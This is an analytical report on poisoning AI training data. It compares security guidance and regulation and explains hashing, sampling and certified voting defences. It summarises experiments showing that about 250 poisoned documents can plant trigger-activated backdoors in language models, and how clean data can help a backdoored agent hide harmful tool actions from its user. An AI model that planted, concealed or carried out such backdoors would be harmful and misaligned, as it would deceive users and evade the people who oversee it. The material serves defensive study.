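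The agencies advise that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This rule misses dormant backdoors and patient attackers. NSA reasons that attackers often want large effects quickly, but some have good reason to go slowly.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from NIST (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack on a model that watches a company's network for intruders and keeps learning from each day's activity. The attacker repeatedly sets off the model's alarm without doing any damage. Over time, the model may learn that this behaviour only causes false alarms and stop reporting it. The attacker can then use the same behaviour in a real attack.

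Each step of this attack is small, so a security team that follows NSA's rule would probably mistake it for drift. The usual fix for drift, which NSA recommends, is to retrain on recent data, but that would make matters worse because the recent data contains the attacker's examples. Megas and colleagues suggest either not letting such a model learn while in use or validating the data first. The accounting firm has a similar problem with customer ratings. If its assistant slowly gets worse, somebody should read a sample of the recent ratings before the firm retrains on them.

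NSA's rule is still a sensible reason to investigate abrupt changes. It is a poor reason to ignore gradual ones.

### Quarantine, bills of materials and prevention

In March 2026 the four countries behind the 2025 sheet, together with Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, issued guidance on AI supply chains. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published it as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It covers models, software and hardware as well as data, and pairs each risk with a question for suppliers, such as how they make sure nobody has tampered with their training data.

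The main addition for training data is quarantine. An organisation should put outside data on a dedicated, isolated system, scan it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move it to internal systems only after it passes a basic security check. The accounting firm could do this with both the hub dataset and the scraped pages.

Quarantine works well against malicious software, because a harmful file on an isolated machine can't reach the ticket archive. It works less well against poisoned data, which does damage only when a model learns from it. If the scanner misses a false answer about payroll tax, the answer will leave quarantine with the rest of the data. The agencies concede that the effectiveness of security tools for AI "can be hard to verify". For poisoning, the main benefit of quarantine may be that it gives somebody time to read a sample.

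NCSC-NZ also considers prevention often more effective than detection for data risks. The argument is that training sets are large and complex, so poison is hard to find once it is in them, especially if the data was already bad at the source, and avoiding unknown sources is simpler. However, developers of large models cannot get enough text from sources they know, and the recommended preventive measures include testing and reviewing the data, which are forms of detection. In practice, the advice amounts to looking for poison before training instead of afterwards. This is sound because deleting a bad file is much easier than removing what a model has learned from it.

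The agencies want organisations to require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) from suppliers and to maintain their own. They recommend choosing models whose AIBOMs list the sources of training data and any known limitations. How much this helps depends on how detailed the AIBOM is. If the maker of the accounting firm's base model lists "public web pages, 2025", the entry is accurate but useless for tracing a poisoned forum. With a dataset's name and version number, the firm could determine whether a newly discovered problem affects its model.

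A firm that compares its model's answers with a reference set also has to protect that set, since the comparison is worthless if someone has poisoned both. This could easily happen to the accounting firm if it takes its test questions and training data from the same ticket archive. A false answer in the archive would then appear in the test as the correct one.

In a short case study, the guidance cites the 2025 sheet as confirmation that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data. The sheet describes cheap ways to poison data but identifies no victims, so it is weak evidence of how often poisoning happens.

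### NIST's overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through a series of overlays, which select the relevant controls and explain how to apply them in a particular setting. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists overlays planned for five uses: LLM-based assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

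The latest document on the page is an outline of the predictive AI overlay, which NIST (2026) released in January. It contains eleven worked examples of controls, and some of them apply ordinary security measures to training data more clearly than ISO 27001 does:

- **Least privilege (AC-6).** Organisations consider giving each training pipeline its own identity and limiting its account to specific datasets. At the accounting firm, the program that cleans scraped pages would then be unable to write to the ticket archive.
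- **Baseline configuration (CM-2) and impact analyses (CM-4).** The record of approved settings includes data and pipeline configurations, and anyone who proposes a change has to consider its effect on the data pipeline. This narrows the gap in ISO 27001, where change control may not cover datasets, though a "data configuration" could still mean the settings and not the rows.
- **Quality metrics (SA-15(1)).** An organisation can set acceptable levels of trust and reliability for its training data. NIST does not expect it to deploy a model that misses its metrics. As with ISO 42001, the organisation chooses the levels itself.
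- **System monitoring (SI-4(2)).** Monitoring tools track interactions with all the datasets used in development, and automated methods look for attempts at poisoning.

NIST links each example to the attacks it addresses, using the numbering in its 2025 taxonomy. Four of the eleven examples link to some form of data poisoning, but none links to backdoor poisoning. The monitoring example mentions poisoning in its text but links only to an attack that extracts information from a model. These omissions may be mistakes in an early draft, and NIST says its list of controls is incomplete.

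The controls that would help most with outside data have no AI guidance yet. NIST proposes to include provenance (SR-4), integrity checks (SI-7) and restricting inputs to trusted sources (SI-10(5)), but has so far only named them. It had planned to release the first two drafts for comment by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, but the project page listed neither draft when NIST last updated it on 20 October. The accounting firm will need the volumes on generative AI and AI developers more than the one on predictive AI, and those come later in the series.

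### NIST's profile and taxonomy

In their draft profile, Megas and colleagues propose a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 3 for each outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks. For organisations securing their own AI systems, they want data provenance to count as heavily as the origin of software and hardware.

They give priority 1 to keeping an inventory of data. Unlike other guidance, they also call for the inventory to record the changes that training programs often make to data in memory without saving the result. Suppose the accounting firm's training script rewords each ticket as it loads, to give the model more variety. The model then learns from text that the firm has never stored. If a dishonest engineer makes the script falsify some answers, a hash of the ticket archive will still match.

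Megas and colleagues consider protecting stored data a top priority for AI, but expect the same encryption and backups that protect other data to be enough. This is plausible for tampering with stored data, but not for data corrupted at its source. They give priority 2 to keeping tested backups of clean training datasets, so that a firm can recover quickly from poisoning.

NIST's web page for the renamed project, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". The comment period ended in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May.

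The taxonomy of attacks is also changing. NIST is building its overlays by matching the attacks in the 2025 edition to controls in SP 800-53, so it may have to revise the overlays if the draft edition of November 2026 changes the categories. Vassilev and colleagues intend the new edition to inform other standards and practice guides, but it sets no requirements. A firm doing a risk assessment now can use the 2025 edition. The OECD notes in its catalogue of AI policies that this edition pairs each category of attack with mitigations and assesses their limitations.

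### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about accounting software would not normally count as high-risk, but the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants would have to follow Articles 10 and 15.

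Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose. The provider's data governance must cover where the data came from, how people collected, labelled and cleaned it, and what gaps or biases it contains. Although the article does not mention attackers, a false record is an error whether someone planted it or entered it by mistake, so Article 10 covers corruption at source better than ISO 27001 does. It is unclear how much checking "the best extent possible" requires, and a provider with millions of records will interpret it differently from one with five thousand.

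Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, providers must have measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that try to manipulate the training data or pre-trained components, such as a base model. This duty applies only "where appropriate", and the measures need only suit the circumstances and the risks.

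The article imposes a general duty to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. This clearly covers an intruder with a stolen password. It may not cover an employee with permission to edit the data, who is not obviously a third party, or someone who posts a false answer on a public forum, which requires no authorisation. The clause on data poisoning does not repeat these limits, so a regulator could reasonably apply it to employees and forum users, though a provider could argue the opposite.

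The Act also separates errors and faults, which it covers under robustness, from deliberate attacks, which it covers under cybersecurity. Researchers tend to treat the two together. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that research on robustness deals with unintended changes in a model's output, whether or not an adversary caused them, and that the cause can lie in the training data. A provider that finds forty wrong records may not know whether they came from an error or an attack, and would be wise to prepare for both.

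These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products.

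One reason for the delay is that the detailed standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explained in July that the new dates would give the EU's standardisation committee time to publish them. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. ISO 42001 is now a European standard, but that status alone does not create this presumption. Until the harmonised standards arrive, providers have to work out for themselves which measures against poisoning are "appropriate".

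The Act requires more evidence than the guidance does. A provider must write technical documentation describing where its datasets came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. For most stand-alone systems, the provider then assesses its own compliance, but some biometric systems and many regulated products need assessment by an outside body. National authorities can ask for the documentation and, where they need it for their work, for access to the training data itself. This access matters most here because a certification auditor may see only the paperwork. A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

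Different rules apply to the company that made the accounting firm's base model. Makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its maker must also provide adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, though that provision does not mention training data.

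### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into a technical specification that April and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The code's thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal.

The code makes the realistic assumption that developers will probably discover poison in public training data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection.

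Recording the date each page was copied can make corrupted data much easier to find. Suppose a forum announces that an intruder controlled a moderator's account from 3 to 9 May and rewrote old answers about tax. If the accounting firm has the dates, it can quickly find and check the pages it copied during or after that week. Otherwise, with only the forum's name on record, it has to suspect everything it ever took from there.

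The code also requires developers to check and sanitise their data, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback. This would apply to the accounting firm's customer ratings. As in the ISO standards, the developer decides how thorough the checks should be.

"Shall" in the code and the standard marks a measure as compulsory for an organisation that claims to conform, but neither document requires an organisation to make that claim. ETSI developed its standard separately from the harmonised standards for the AI Act, so a provider of a high-risk system cannot rely on it alone to comply with the Act.

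### China's pass marks for training data

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to use lawful sources of training data and to work to improve the data's accuracy and truthfulness. The practical details are in TC260-003, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. It became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

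TC260-003 sets out tests for training data before and after collection. Before collecting from a source, a developer samples it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The developer repeats this check on the collected data, then samples the full set of training data for two more tests. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. Software using keywords and classifiers checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of those items must pass.

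An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Many of these concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and violations of other people's rights. The list also includes inaccurate content in services that need to be especially reliable, such as medical advice.

These tests show that a government can set a numerical threshold for training data and that an assessor can repeat the measurement. Testing a source before collection is especially useful because it can keep out a bad forum entirely. However, the tests are meant to find forbidden content and would do little against a competent poisoner. A sample of 4,000 items can contain 160 failures and still pass. A poisoned item might not even count as a failure, since a polite support ticket with one odd string of characters breaks none of the content rules.

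TC260-003 contains one conventional security control that would help against corrupted training data. It bars one person from both labelling data and reviewing the labels in the same task, which extends the segregation of duties in ISO 27001 to labelling.

Providers can assess themselves or hire an outside assessor. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must include the results in a filing to the cyberspace regulator. The regulator can then question them, which gives the provider a reason to do the sampling properly.

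### Who has to comply, and who checks

| Rules | Who has to comply | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA data security sheet and NCSC-NZ supply-chain guidance | Nobody | Certificates and AIBOMs, if a buyer asks for them | The buyer |
| NIST overlays and profile | Nobody at present, as both are drafts | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documentation, including the origin of the data | Often the provider itself; national authorities can inspect the data |
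| UK code and ETSI standard | Organisations that claim to conform | Records of sources, dates and checks | The organisation itself, or a customer |
| Chinese corpus rules | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China | Sampling results and an assessment report | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator |

If the accounting firm is in Europe and only builds its support assistant, none of the rules in the table requires it to check its training data. But support tickets usually contain personal information, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to protect against unlawful alteration as well as theft. This requirement covers an intruder editing the ticket archive, but not false answers in scraped pages that contain no personal information.

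A customer is the most likely source of a binding duty covering the scraped pages. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to put security requirements and audit rights into their contracts with AI suppliers. A bank that buys the accounting software could require the firm to keep dated records of every page it scrapes, have an accountant read a sample before each training run, and show the bank the results. This duty would be stricter than any the Western guidance imposes, and the bank would have a reason to check that the firm was meeting it.

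## What hashes, sampling and voting can guarantee

Suppose the accounting firm accepts the bank's terms and sends it a hash of every file in the training set, a signed log of changes, and a report on the sample of scraped pages that the firm's accountant read. The hashes and the log can show almost for certain that nobody altered a file after a particular moment. The sample gives only a probability of catching bad data, which is tiny if a few bad documents are spread through a very large dataset. The firm could also train its models so that a limited amount of poison provably can't change their answers, but tolerating 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 models.

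### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A matching hash proves that a file is the same as a reference copy. With a sound modern hash function, nobody knows how to construct a different file that has the same hash. The check works against anyone who can change the file but not the stored hash. An intruder who can write to both will replace the file and its hash, so the firm should keep its hashes on a separate system with different passwords.

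A digital signature proves that the holder of a private key approved a specific file. An intruder who takes over the hub's download page can replace the dataset and any hash printed beside it, but can't sign the replacement without the publisher's key. Signatures don't protect against a dishonest publisher or a stolen key, and they don't show that a file is current. An attacker could serve last year's release, which contains bad records the publisher has since removed, and its signature would still be valid.

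In an append-only log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. This protects against the log's own administrator if somebody else keeps a copy of the latest hash. If the firm sends that hash to the bank every month, the bank can detect whether the firm has rewritten February's entries in June. But anyone with permission to add entries can add a false one.

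*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of poisoning that uses recordings of Melbourne traffic, proposes signatures and Merkle trees for training data. A program builds a Merkle tree by hashing every record, then repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. Anyone who holds that last hash can check a single record without rehashing the whole collection. Checking one of the study's roughly 9,600 sound clips takes about 14 other hashes, and checking one of a billion documents takes about 30.

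### One file, tampered with or bad from the start

On Monday the firm's crawler copies a forum page that says businesses must keep tax records for six years. A program computes the page's hash, which begins 7c1e, and logs it with the address and the time. On Wednesday night an intruder with a stolen password changes "six" to "two" in the stored copy. On Friday the training script hashes the page again before loading it, gets a hash that begins b04d, and stops because it doesn't match the logged one. Without needing to know anything about tax, an engineer restores Monday's copy from the backup, confirms that its hash matches the log, and restarts the run.

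Suppose a forum user had already written "two years" on Sunday. The crawler copies the page on Monday, and the program logs a hash that begins b04d. On Friday the hash still begins b04d, so the script loads the page and the model learns the wrong rule. If an engineer had spotted the mistake on Thursday and corrected the page without updating the log, the correction would have failed the check and stopped the run.

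New Zealand's NCSC warns of this limit for both hashes and signatures in its supply-chain guidance. Hashing a dataset earlier leaves less time for unnoticed changes, which is one reason for curators to publish their own hashes.

Cleaning complicates the check because it changes the files. Vassilev and colleagues suggest protecting a dataset's integrity after cleaning, but a firm that hashes only the cleaned version can't tell whether someone altered the raw pages before that. Hashing each page on arrival and again after cleaning is safer.

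### The arithmetic of reading a sample

Since a hash can't reveal a page that was false from the start, somebody has to look at the content. Suppose a dataset has N documents, of which k are bad, and a reader picks n at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − k/N of being good. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad document is therefore

1 − (1 − k/N)^n

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports experiments in which 250 bad documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If a billion documents include 250 bad ones, a reader who checks 10,000 at random has about a 0.25% chance of picking even one of them. For a 95% chance, the reader would need to check about 12 million. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes a sample of about 3N/k, where N is the total number of documents and k is the number of bad ones.

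The table shows how this changes with the size of the dataset. The last column is based on an assumed rate of one document a minute and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Documents in the dataset, 250 of them bad | Chance that a sample of 10,000 includes a bad one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 1,200 | 20 hours |
| 10 million | 22% | 120,000 | 1 year |
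| 1 billion | 0.25% | 12 million | 100 years |

Sampling is therefore practical for a fine-tuning set like the accounting firm's, but it is close to useless against an attack this small on the training data of a large base model.

These figures also hold only if the reader recognises a bad document on sight. If an accountant notices only half of the false answers, k is in effect 125 and the sample has to be twice as large. If the poison looks like an honest opinion about payroll tools, the reader may never recognise it, however large the sample.

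### Why percentage pass marks miss small attacks

China's pass mark of 96% on 4,000 sampled items can let many bad documents into a large dataset. An otherwise perfect dataset of a billion documents would fail only if roughly 40 million of them, or 4%, were bad. Even if all 4,000 items were good, the tester could be 95% confident only that less than about 0.075% of the dataset was bad, which could still be almost 750,000 documents.

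A stricter pass mark would help with general quality, but it would still limit only the share of bad documents, not their number. Even if a regulator could confirm that 99.99% of a billion documents were good, 100,000 bad ones could remain, and the backdoor in the example needs only 250.

Software can check the whole dataset, so sampling is unnecessary, but it still has to recognise which examples are corrupted. Many cleaning tools look for examples that differ from the rest. One older method described by Vassilev and colleagues adds examples to the training set one at a time and rejects any that lower the model's accuracy. That could catch a crude attack, but a good backdoor example does not lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that cleaning works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy.

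Without some assumption about the attack, backdoors have been shown to be indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. If 250 documents contain the same odd string followed by the same sentence, this could be a backdoor or a company's standard email footer. An algorithm can find the poisoned examples if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but the defender has no guarantee that it is.

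### Outvoting the poison

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a particular answer, so nobody has to identify the corrupted data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed one based on splitting the data and taking a vote.

Suppose the accounting firm wants a model that sorts support tickets into urgent and routine. It divides its labelled tickets into 1,000 parts and trains a separate model on each part. All 1,000 models then vote on each new ticket, and the majority decides. Each training ticket's part depends only on that ticket's hash, so an attacker who inserts one ticket changes only one part and at most one vote.

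If 751 models would call a new ticket urgent and 249 would call it routine, 250 inserted tickets could at worst turn 250 votes. The result would then be 501 to 499, and the answer would still be "urgent". In general, the number of insertions or deletions that an answer can withstand is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one extra vote for the runner-up if it would win a tie. Tolerating 250 insertions therefore takes a lead of roughly 500 votes. The lead can't be larger than the number of models, so the firm needs at least 500 models, and with only 500 they would have to be unanimous. Altering an existing ticket counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered version may go into a different part. The same lead protects against only 125 alterations.

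The proof depends only on the number of bad samples, so it covers corruption at source as well as tampering. It also applies if the firm has already trained on data that may contain poison. A large enough lead in the vote means that the models would have given the same answer without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) states that the method also protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

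The proof shows only that poison didn't change the answer, which may have been wrong anyway. The proof holds only if the same data always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part and fix the random numbers used in training.

### More models, less data for each

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and German traffic signs. The last column gives the largest attack for which at least half of the test images were guaranteed to still be classified correctly.

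| Images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None: under half were correct to begin with |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

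Digits are easy enough that a majority vote of 3,000 models was right 93% of the time, even though each model learned from only about 20 images and was right about half the time. Photographs are harder, and going from 50 models to 250 weakened the protection because each model had too little data. The models disagreed more, which reduced the winning label's lead. None of the photograph or traffic-sign ensembles came close to tolerating 250 insertions.

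Protection is much easier if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on the photographs and was still 89% accurate. This version would suit the accounting firm if the firm trusted its own tickets but not the contractor who labels them.

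*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also deals with changed labels, and uses information from inside the models to measure the most damage an attack could do. The basic proof assumes that one bad sample is enough to change a model's vote, which may be too pessimistic.

### Why voting doesn't suit pre-training

Training many models for a vote can take less time than training one large model, because each sees only part of the data and can be smaller. Wang and Feizi tested this on 1.28 million shrunken photographs in 1,000 categories. Training one large model took 5.3 hours on a single graphics card, while training 16 narrower ones took 2.9 hours in total. But classifying the 50,000 test images took roughly six to eight times as long with 16 models, depending on how many images the program processed at once. A vote among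 16 models can also tolerate at most eight insertions.

The amount of data matters more. Wang and Feizi estimate the largest useful number of models by dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples a model needs to learn the task. If a ticket sorter needs 1,000 examples, an archive of 200,000 tickets can support about 200 models. If all the models agreed, their vote would withstand up to 100 insertions.

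*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this ratio limits every possible defence. If the conjecture is right, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Refinements can still strengthen the guarantees, as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) does by using each sample in several models in a controlled way. But a defender who wants to tolerate hundreds of bad samples would still need hundreds of times more data than the task requires.

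Developers of large language models have little data to spare. If a developer split 11 trillion tokens among 500 models, each would get 22 billion, enough to train only a far smaller model. The developer would then have to run all 500 models to produce each word of an answer.

Voting would also suppress rare knowledge, because the method can't distinguish a rare fact from rare poison. If only three documents in the training set explain an obscure tax exemption, at most three of the 500 models will have been trained on them, and the other 497 can outvote those three.

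Fine-tuning is more promising. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the method to models that write text. In one test, an attacker altered 10% of a set of human preferences between replies to make the model mention a chosen subject. When the subject was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% against 20 models that voted on each token. With a setting that made the output more random, the rates were 37.1% and 3.0%.

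These results are encouraging for a firm that trains on customer ratings, but they are not guarantees. An attack on 10% of the data is far too large for 20 votes to rule out. Voting probably helped because an unwanted word appears only if many models choose it at the same moment.

As a less resource-intensive way to use several models, New Zealand's NCSC suggests comparing their outputs and investigating any that stand out. It considers even this too complex and demanding for some lower-risk uses.

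### How damage grows with the share of poison

A developer who can't keep all poison out may want to know how much harm a given amount will do. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how a model's general quality falls as the share of poison in its pre-training data rises. It measures quality by perplexity on clean text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, and does not measure whether a backdoor worked.

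They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with different shares of poison. The poisoned examples were short chats in which a trigger led to either random characters or a passage in French. In each case they compared the poisoned model with a clean one that had the same design and training schedule. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

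damage ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a, which was not a whole number, shows how quickly the damage shrinks as poison becomes rarer. Halving the poison would halve the damage if a were 1, and cut it to a quarter if a were 2.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. A fully trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a smooth bowl. A little poison pushes the ball sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and its height rises with the square of that distance, so it grows as ε². Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth model of this kind gives a whole-number exponent, normally 2. The real system must therefore be less smooth than this theory assumes.

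Their explanation assumes that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data, and that the training method caps the influence of such examples. A higher cap keeps more of this information but also gives poison more influence, so the best cap depends on the amount of poison. Balancing the two effects produces a fractional exponent.

They work this out exactly for a simplified form of linear regression in which each example affects only one parameter. A number q describes how rare extreme examples are, with a higher q meaning fewer of them. The exponent then depends on how much data there is for each parameter:

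- **Ample data:** the exponent is 2 − 2/q. Each parameter learns from many clean examples, which dilute the poison.
- **Limited data:** the exponent is q/(q + 2). Most parameters see no poison, but a parameter that does see some has few clean examples to outweigh it.

When q is 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5. Cutting the share of poison by a factor of 100 would then cut the damage by a factor of 100 with ample data, but only by a factor of 10 with limited data. Simulations of the simplified model matched both formulas.

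The link to language models is looser. Halder and colleagues argue that training time acts as the cap. Early training mostly settles the parameters that strongly affect the model's predictions. Longer training reaches combinations of parameters with weaker effects, which a small amount of poison can shift substantially. The theory predicts that the exponent starts near 1 in both small and large models, then, as training continues, falls in small models and rises in large ones.

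The measured exponents broadly followed this pattern, but this is only modest support for the theory. Halder and colleagues used the results to decide which models counted as small or large, and the theory contains quantities that they did not measure independently. They found evidence in a model with 168 million parameters for one key assumption, that a trained model has many of these weak combinations. They acknowledge that several other assumptions are untested, including that the training runs were about the right length for the law to appear.

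According to the theory, the fitted curve also may not hold for very small shares of poison, where the limited-data exponent may take over. For 250 poisoned documents in a billion, ε is 0.000025%. If C were 1, the exponents of 1 and 0.5 from the earlier example would raise perplexity by 0.000025% and 0.05% respectively. Even the larger rise would be easy to miss among ordinary differences between training runs, so a developer couldn't rely on perplexity to detect a backdoor planted with so few documents.

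## Controlled experiments on poisoned training data

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published in October 2025. They found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data, at least for the simple backdoors they tested. Earlier researchers had usually measured poison as a share, which made very large datasets seem fairly safe, because poisoning even 0.1% of a billion documents would take a million bad ones.

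### 250 documents at every size

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes, got half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination three times. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

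The researchers tested each model by giving it 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of what it wrote. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. At 250 documents, the poison made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. A chart in Anthropic's account of the study shows that the smallest model was affected least by the 250 documents.

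The researchers found a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

Writing 250 into a standard as a safe limit would be a mistake, because the number depends on the behaviour the attacker wants and on how the developer trains the model. In one test, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate (how far each example shifts the model) to a sixteenth of its original value.

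The study also leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more harmful behaviour. Its largest model has 13 billion parameters, compared with 520 billion for the model in NIST's taxonomy. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to make a model produce gibberish.

The researchers also added the poisoned documents directly to the training set. Anthropic argues that a real attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the data, and that the number of documents is a lesser one. If so, a firm gains more from controlling who can contribute data than from limiting how much each person contributes.

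### Clean training afterwards

Souly and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch to German in response to a trigger, then continued pre-training it on clean data. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, although every version had worked almost perfectly at first. Clean training also made the backdoor more selective, so that phrases resembling the trigger stopped activating it. A tester would then be less likely to find the remaining backdoor by accident.

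When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 further clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. This suggests a simple precaution for the accounting firm, which could train on the scraped pages first and on its own reviewed tickets last. This order would not protect against poison in the tickets, and the firm may not have enough reviewed tickets to make much difference.

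Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much faster. A hundred examples of German questions with English answers were enough to cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did. A firm that doesn't know its assistant approves refunds when it receives an odd string could write examples against that behaviour only by luck.

It is still unclear how well backdoors from pre-training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a backdoor that made the model output gibberish survived this later training when only 0.001% of the pre-training tokens were poisoned. According to Souly and colleagues, backdoors in the same study that were designed to bypass safety training mostly did not survive. Developers should not rely on later training as a control, though it may help.

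### When it helps to add clean data

The NSA's advice to dilute poisoned data with clean data, published five months before these results, looks ineffective against backdoors. In the fine-tuning experiments, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5 results implies that an attacker could offset that increase with only about five more poisoned examples, though they warn that such formulas are sensitive to the range of data. Earlier training on clean data doesn't seem to protect a model either. A model near the end of pre-training learned the German backdoor about as quickly as one a quarter of the way through.

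The likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger. A model trained on a billion clean pages and 250 poisoned ones can learn how to respond to the trigger only from the 250, because the string appears nowhere else. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers some mathematical support from a much simpler case, a single artificial neuron, which is protected only weakly when poison is rare. If the share of poison falls by a factor of 10,000, an attack needs a trigger 10 times as strong against a neuron that learns its own features, and 100 times as strong against a less flexible learner.

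Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found that clean data can even help hide a backdoor. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters 161 times to work as an agent that acts through software tools. The backdoor made it take an extra, harmful action that its reply to the user never mentioned. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even where they made up 49% of the data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often took the harmful action without the trigger, which made the backdoor much easier to catch. Among models that learned the backdoor, it stayed almost entirely hidden in 31 of the 36 trained on at least as much clean data as poisoned data, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on less clean data. The amount of clean data varied only about fourfold, so these results are weaker evidence than those from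 the GPT-3.5 experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

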